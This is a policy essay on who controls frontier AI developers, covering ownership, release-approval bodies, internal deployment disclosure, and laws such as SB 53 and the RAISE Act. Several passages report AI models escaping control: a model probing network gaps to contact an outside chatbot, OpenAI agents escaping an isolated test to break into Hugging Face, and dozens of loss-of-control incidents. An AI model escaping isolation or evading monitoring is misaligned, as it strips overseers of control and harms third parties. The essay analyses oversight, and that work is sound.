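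How much the public can learn about who owns a Chinese developer depends heavily on whether it has sold shares to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to name their major shareholders. Zhipu's backers include funds belonging to several Chinese city governments. MiniMax's include Alibaba and Tencent, and some of its shares carry extra votes. DeepSeek is private and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, helped start. China's company register names the shareholders of private firms, but these firms publish no prospectus to explain any agreements among them. Since November 2024 the authorities have also collected the names of beneficial owners, in a register that is closed to the public. Even a complete list of owners would understate the state's influence, because Chinese officials can direct a company in which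 the state owns nothing.

### Questions about risk

Ownership disclosure is most useful for showing who can replace the board. That person or body can eventually replace the chief executive too, and so has final control if the managers become reckless. At Meta, one man holds this power. At OpenAI, a non-profit that shares many directors with the company holds it. At Anthropic, a trust controls most board seats and the founders control the rest. Ownership disclosure does not show who approves the release of a particular model, and Frazier could not find this stated in Anthropic's prospectus either.

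Disclosure can also show which investors profit when a company develops AI faster. Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares privately alongside the public offering, to seven buyers: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. These five gain if the company's value rises and if it orders more equipment, and a decision to train models more slowly could reduce both gains. The trustees have no such interest, which is the best argument for letting them choose directors.

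A foreign investor, or one that is also a business partner, may want influence for its own reasons, and the share register partly shows whether it has any. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares with no general vote, so neither can direct the company through its shareholding. These shares usually gain a vote if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the founders' 50.1% stays the same.

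The contracts give the suppliers other kinds of power. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money to pay the rent on that equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google had promised Anthropic a further $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions. It has now provided half of that money by buying shares, and the other half is still conditional. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, spread over many years. About $70.7 billion of that is due within twelve months of the end of September.

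A company with bills of that size may find it hard to stop selling a profitable model, no matter who elects its directors. It could also hesitate to offend a supplier it cannot quickly replace. Zinner notes that having these contractual rights does not mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Readers know about the rights only because a prospectus covers much more than ownership, whereas a list of shareholders alone would have shown Google as a passive investor.

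Informal influence is even harder to see in company documents. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anyone reading the company's ownership documents would have expected the dismissal to stand. The documents showed who could dismiss Altman, but to make the decision last, the board also needed employees to stay and investors to keep funding the company.

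### Readers without a vote

One objection is that ownership disclosure is useless to most of its readers, since an investor can study all five of Anthropic's share classes and still be unable to change a decision. This does not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its public offering, raising about $81 billion before the banks bought extra shares, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November. The lack of real votes may have lowered the price investors paid, but it did not prevent a huge sale. Investors have had little financial reason to hold out for votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

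The objection holds for shareholder votes, but other readers can also influence a company. California's attorney general obtained written terms on the Foundation's control of OpenAI without needing shares in the company. Officials have to know who holds which rights before they can bargain over them, and New York will require large developers to file ownership details with the state. If a regulator knew that a developer's founders and staff could vote to overrule its safety trust, the regulator could ask the company to give notice before any such vote.

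Employees at Anthropic can use the information even more directly because they hold one of the share classes. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders would need employees' votes to overrule the trust. Employees who understand that can refuse, or ask for something in return. Employees at other developers have no such vote, but the events of 2023 at OpenAI suggest that they can still decide who runs the company. OpenAI's employees used that power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had removed, so informed and influential employees will not always side with the overseers.

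Customers are in a weaker position, and most will never ask who elects a developer's directors. A government or bank that plans to rely on one developer for years could reasonably ask for notice of any change in control and the right to end its contract if one occurs. A similar clause could have helped xAI's customers in 2024, when the company gave up its public benefit status and hardly anyone noticed.

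## Who decides whether a model is built, used or released

A share register shows who can replace a developer's directors, but managers make most of the decisions that affect public safety. Training a model, letting staff work with it and putting it on sale each need approval, possibly from different people following different rules. OpenAI has published enough of its rules for an outsider to follow most of its process for approving a release.

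### A release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff run automated tests before a release to see whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. They send the results to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them, ask for deeper tests or conclude that the model has reached such a level. If it has, the panel also judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough.

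The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. OpenAI's leaders may act without a recommendation, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding one. They also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could overrule it and appoint different members when the terms end. But overruling the group would be hard to hide from employees, who can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material.

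The main check on OpenAI's chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors. Under the 2025 framework, the committee could review decisions and demand information, and the board could reverse a decision. California's attorney general obtained firmer terms when OpenAI restructured that October. The attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, not in the commercial company. It also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's risk thresholds.

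A right of approval is stronger than a power to halt, because a release has to wait until the committee agrees. A committee that can only halt releases must notice a problem and act in time to stop one. The contract should settle which rule applies to an ordinary release, but OpenAI had to share it only with the attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The public therefore does not know what the committee gets to approve.

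The committee also needs to know what is happening at the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and receives the same AI safety information as that board, but this right would not help him if managers kept a troubling test result from the board. The committee can demand reports from managers, but it has to know what to ask for. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

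### Directors on both boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the commercial company's board, so every other member of his committee must have been a director of the company the committee was meant to restrain. A director who had backed a product launch as a member of the company's board might have to consider stopping it as a member of the committee.

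The memorandum addresses the legal side of this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. It also requires directors on both boards to take annual training in their duties. These rules are useful if someone challenges a decision, but directors will still know what a delay would cost. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

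The attorneys general of California and Delaware both asked for more separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, but not the company's, about a month before the deadline, which appears to satisfy Delaware. California's wording is less clear because it refers to a "current" director in addition to Kolter, which could mean someone who was already serving in October 2025. A second independent director matters most for release decisions if he has a vote on the safety committee.

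### Two delayed releases

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times". In many other cases, he said, its requests for more information had delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's account is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, but weaker evidence that it could stop a release the chief executive badly wanted, because Kolter described no such dispute. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. It may have waited a week for a missing test result, or kept a dangerous model off the market for months.

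| Body at OpenAI | Role in a release | Can it stop one? | What others learn about its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews tests and safeguards, then recommends | No | Employees can request a summary of its recommendation |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes management's final decision | Yes | OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary |
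| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety decisions, with an approval right of unpublished scope | Yes, even if the model is within the risk thresholds | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays, without the models or reasons |

### Anthropic and other developers

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus leaving release decisions to the board. Without such a rule, nobody has to ask the directors before releasing a model, but the directors could still use their general authority over the company to insist on approving every release or to forbid a particular one.

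A prospectus is also an unusual place for a release procedure, which would normally be in a company's safety framework. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision. If they chose to release a model that needed stronger safeguards, they first had to show the decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the 2025 text fits Frazier's remark because it gave the directors notice but no vote. The trust could respond to a bad decision by replacing directors, and the board could then replace the chief executive, but by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

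Other developers' 2025 frameworks were less specific about who makes decisions. Google DeepMind left approval to an internal governance body, and Meta left it to a leadership team. xAI planned to assign each major risk an "owner" on its staff, but this does not establish who may approve a release. None of the three explicitly gave an outside body a veto like the one OpenAI's committee has.

### Reviews before release

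OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's controls on decisions made before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary, sets out the process. A model starts in research, then goes to employees for their ordinary work, and then to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

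This adds to the 2025 framework, which focused on release. But the word "may" could allow managers to choose which decisions the group examines and send it only the easy ones. A more useful disclosure would state which decisions the group must review and who approves the rest.

OpenAI also says that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An outsider would want to know who may give that order, and whether a senior manager can cancel it. In an incident on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. Part of that delay may have been technical, but a faster switch would not shorten any time people spent deciding what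 to do.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts at a task. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. Such a document would be a stronger check if someone outside the training team had to accept it.

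OpenAI's written rules have not kept up with its models. Its 2025 framework set out no specific safeguards for models at the highest risk level, "Critical", and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not updated the framework and was improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI did announce protections, including isolated testing and extra monitoring, so the complaint is about the lack of a standard set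 in advance. A company that writes the standard after building the model can more easily choose one that the model will pass.

The old text also makes it harder to tell who is in charge, because it refers to a single OpenAI board and there are now two. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The new document refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 framework for details of who makes deployment decisions, but that appendix describes the company before its restructuring.

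Even an up-to-date procedure depends on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about such staff, in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Readers cannot resolve this dispute from a framework that names committees but not the size or reporting line of the teams that supply their evidence.

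### Models that never reach the public

A model can cause harm before anyone proposes to release it, and so before a release committee has reason to review it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

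OpenAI's later account, as Not For Private Gain summarizes it, describes several decisions made before the attack. In May, staff noticed that AI agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages. On 27 June, people responding to suspicious activity traced it to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming testing on 7 July. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

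Any of these decisions might have looked like routine engineering to the person making it. The public does not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before the attack. The memorandum covers the company's safety practices in developing models as well as releasing them, so the committee had grounds to get involved. A rule requiring staff to report every breach of isolation to the committee would have been more useful here than a veto over releases.

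The attack happened during testing, not internal deployment. A model deployed internally usually has more access. At OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, such a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. The company now tests its frontier models before internal deployment for signs that they will try to get around security limits, and monitors all use of them once they are deployed internally.

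OpenAI's published commitments cover only some internal use of its models. The 2025 framework applies to employee-only AI agents if the agents are substantially more capable than earlier systems. The 2026 framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent human oversight. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the rules for a public release also apply when employees get the same model months earlier.

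*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that developers' internal use of their models will become more important. The most advanced systems exist first inside the company that makes them, and a developer that can automate its own research may prefer to keep its best model from competitors. If developers publish safety information only when they release a model, the public would learn about such a system late or not at all.

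### Reporting on internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should disclose about the models they use internally. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. Stix and colleagues include only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Under their definition, a developer would not have to report that it was using a coding model already on sale to help train the model's successor.

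The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work on the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restricts the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards.
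- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, what rules and reporting channels apply to staff, which worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how it reviews its practices, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

Some information about these decisions would be easy to publish and quite revealing. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test its Claude Mythos Preview model for dangerous tendencies before giving staff wide access to it. An outside expert can judge whether that was long enough. Knowing who has access would also help, because a model that only five executives can use without restrictions raises different concerns from one that thousands of engineers share.

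None of the governance questions directly covers who approves an internal deployment or who can end it. Charnock and colleagues also pick out four disclosures that developers should make first. Only one is in the governance category, and it concerns monitoring the models' behaviour, so a developer could make all four without saying who was in charge.

The proposal from Stix and colleagues would fill much of this gap. Each developer would set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise these decisions and enforce the rules on who may use a system. The developer would also write a system card describing the system's abilities, test results and safeguards before staff start using it. Employees with clearance and relevant government agencies would receive this information. Charnock and colleagues prefer a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's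 use of its models changes significantly. A card written beforehand can influence the decision to start using a model, while regular reports are better for spotting later changes, such as an AI research assistant gradually taking over work that people used to check.

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has drawbacks. A competitor might learn about a company's research strategy, or speed up its own work after seeing a rival devote more computing to internal research. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. A company might examine itself less closely if it had to publish what it found. It might also use a competitor's weaker rules to argue that its own were good enough.

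Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general summary and give the details in confidence to a regulator or independent evaluator. For example, a company might tell the public that a person reviews all changes to its training code, and tell the evaluator which team does this, how long each review takes and how often reviewers reject a change. This would deal with most of the security and commercial concerns. Charnock and colleagues concede that it would not protect a company from a regulator who found its practices inadequate, but that is a poor reason to withhold the details from the regulator.

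They also concede that outsiders may struggle to verify the reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written account could count against them later. This seems optimistic, since the evidence that would contradict the account is also inside the company. Access for evaluators is a better safeguard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examine their most capable internal models for a risk report it produced. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A written description of those systems would probably not have revealed these weaknesses.

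### Powers, decisions and records

A committee may never use a power it has on paper, or may use it without leaving a record that others can check, so its formal powers and its use of them need separate disclosures. To show the formal powers of its Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI could publish its contract with the Foundation and the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. Neither document should reveal much about how OpenAI's models work.

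A yearly count of the committee's reviews and delays would show how it uses its power, especially if OpenAI included the length of each delay and the general reason for it. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include a similar account, and an explanation of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, in its first annual report on its mission. The California Attorney General secured the annual report but did not require it to cover these subjects. His office can raise them privately with senior company managers, who must be available to meet it every quarter.

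Kolter's testimony is a participant's account under oath, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release, but it is not a record made at the time. The best record would contain the advisory group's recommendation, the chief executive's decision, any action by the committee, and the date and reasons for each. OpenAI has committed to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so part of this record should already exist for an auditor to check.

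Such a file would also help explain why a committee never stops anything. If the advisory group supported every release, the committee might have had no reason to object. If the group opposed three releases and the chief executive went ahead with all of them, the committee's failure to object would be much more worrying.

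## What laws and public pledges require

American AI developers largely chose what to publish about their safety decisions until 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect and made some disclosures mandatory. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The European Union has its own rules, and publicly traded developers must also follow securities law. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell the public who approves a model's release.

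### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects.

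Most of the ten concern testing, safeguards and security, but two deal directly with governance. The developer must describe how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its own procedures. The law does not specify which practices to describe or in how much detail. A developer that wrote "senior leaders review the evidence before deployment" could argue that it had complied, although readers would not know which leaders were involved or whether any of them could stop a release. The framework need not cover ownership or the board.

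A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This requirement partly addresses the unexplained revisions that Zhu found in developers' safety frameworks. However, the company first judges which changes are material, and it could justify a revision in general terms without listing each change.

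When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from internal use of its models. It generally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". These filings are exempt from the state's public-records law, so from 2027 the public will see only an annual report that combines and anonymises information about incidents.

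Civil penalties can reach $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. MoFo's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the state attorney general enforces them. A developer can face a penalty for violating its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

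### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. The rewritten version uses California's size thresholds and most of its wording, but is stricter in several places. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in their frameworks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" each one. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they need the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

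The new regulator is an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the office can make rules to implement the Act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. S. 8828 specifically allows the office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could try to require every developer to state who can approve a release and who can block one, without a new law.

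### New York's ownership filing

New York also requires large developers to disclose some of their owners. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially.

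*Large frontier developer disclosure*, a section of New York's General Business Law, sets different thresholds for disclosing the owners of private and public companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the list covers only those who own 50% or more at the time of filing. The higher threshold may reflect an assumption that securities law already covers listed companies.

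OpenAI is private, so it will have to name the OpenAI Foundation as a 26% owner. It will not have to mention the Foundation's power over the board, because the section does not cover rights to appoint directors.

Anthropic is harder to classify. It is now publicly traded, so the 50% threshold applies. The co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. If "interest" means an economic stake, Anthropic could file an empty list, since the holding company has no such stake and even Amazon owns only 14.6%. If "interest" includes voting power, the holding company passes the threshold and Anthropic must name it.

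The answer is unclear because the Act defines neither "interest" nor "beneficially own". One argument for naming the holding company is that federal securities rules treat a person who can vote a share as its beneficial owner, even if someone else receives the profits. But New York did not adopt that definition, and a company could reply that a stake with no economic value is not ownership in the ordinary sense. The same uncertainty arises at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes but a much smaller economic stake.

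Under either reading, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably not appear on Anthropic's list, because it has no general vote and no economic stake. Anthropic could therefore name the founders' company in its filing and omit the body that elects most of its board. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would also have had to list Amazon and Google.

The public may not see these lists. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, without their contact details, but the section does not specify whether that list will include their owners. Because the legislature excluded only contact details, it arguably meant everything else to be public, but the section could also be read to require only the developers' names. If the office does not publish the owners, someone might still obtain the statements through a public-records request. The Act expressly exempts incident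 reports and internal-use assessments from New York's public-records law, but not ownership statements, although general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, could still apply. The office could settle the matter with a rule.

A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The developer may also face a larger penalty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations for which the attorney general can seek $1 million or more.

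### The EU Code of Practice

Europe's rules deal more directly with how a company divides responsibility for risk, but most of the information companies provide goes to a regulator rather than the public. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can use the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with these duties, which apply whether or not they sign it.

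The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the processes are adequate. These responsibilities must extend from the board to operational teams, with adequate staff and money for each. A signatory's safety framework must describe this allocation and explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the signatory's decisions to develop, release or use a model.

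Signatories give the framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and review it at least once a year. They also send the AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time it goes on the market. They publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European customers may not know which executive is responsible for a danger even when the AI Office does.

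Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than either state could collect for a single violation.

### Securities law

American securities law requires the fullest public account of ownership. Disclosure begins with a prospectus like Anthropic's. After listing, a company must file annual and quarterly reports, and it normally has four business days to report certain major events, including a change of control, a director's departure or an amendment to its charter. It must also identify holders of more than 5% of any class of voting stock and explain how its board oversees risk. At Anthropic, the 5% rule covers the founders' single share and the trust's single share, because each is a separate class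 of voting stock. A large holder of non-voting stock can fall outside the rule, although the company may still have to disclose its dealings with that holder.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek penalties for false or missing information, and investors can sue. These sanctions are stronger than New York's daily fine, but they are meant to protect investors. A company has to disclose how it decides to release models only if this is important to investors or falls under a specific rule. OpenAI delayed its listing in September 2026, so most of these duties do not yet apply to it.

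### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
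- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that problems get fixed

This design is more demanding than SB 53's, which requires neither an outside auditor nor a board committee. But none of the four layers involves publishing anything. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and the public cannot learn from the accord whether a signatory has appointed an auditor.

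No agency enforces it either. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. State law could give the pledge some indirect force. SB 53 forbids large developers from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could violate that rule by announcing that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, but not by staying silent.

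### Compliance and enforcement

The largest developers have produced the documents that SB 53 requires, but some keep their legal and voluntary commitments separate. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, according to the website TensorFeed (2026). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework the following May. A company that separates its commitments can put the demanding ones in the voluntary document and argue that breaking them does not breach its legal duty to follow its framework. It would still have to avoid misleading the public about either document.

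When a company writes its own safety rules, ambiguous wording can make a breach hard to establish and give the company a defence. One example is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the release as an example of commitments giving way when they conflict with shipping a model. The watchdog group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

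The Hugging Face attack in July exposed a larger gap in SB 53, which did not cover it. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The gap is partly due to the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the danger is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A serious break-in can therefore fall outside all of these categories. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which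 had opposed the law, made this request in August.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because the unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones.

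The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, while refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, investigators with subpoena power learned of far more incidents than the company had made public, but still could not get full details.

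The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state's other requests may be more serious for OpenAI. They include orders to change its practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

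Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on the older unfair-competition statute and asks for court orders, not damages.

The European Commission has had the power to impose fines for only a few months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still comply with the AI Act. Developers send the important documents to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders would probably not hear about a poor filing unless the Commission took public action or someone leaked it.

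### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent of SB 53, and the Trump administration wants to limit the state laws. According to DWT, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the New York and California laws are possible targets. The administration has also called for legislation to override state laws on AI development. If Congress did this without passing its own ownership rule, New York's ownership filing could disappear, and private developers would no longer have the duty that most resembles those of listed companies.

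The developers disagree about what should replace or supplement state law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' public proposals. OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting. Google proposes annual audits that would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process. Anthropic has the most extensive transparency proposals and wants assessors assigned to companies at random, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. Meta does not mention external audits.

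Anthropic also favours a federal agency that could block a dangerous release, and opposes overriding state law unless the federal standard is at least as strong as its own proposal. But a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, appeared weaker than this. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would have needed no licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on state law because it was "not precise enough". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

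### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. A statute that required a particular test for biological dangers might be obsolete within a year, whereas a developer can replace the tests in its framework and publish the new version. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies and those that wait may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but that does not make the dilemma less real.

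These laws also require little extra from careful companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 legally requires what large developers already claim to do. Companies that had disclosed less have to change more, and Lawfare gives xAI as an example. Without a legal duty to disclose, a company that publishes its weaknesses can lose business to one that does not.

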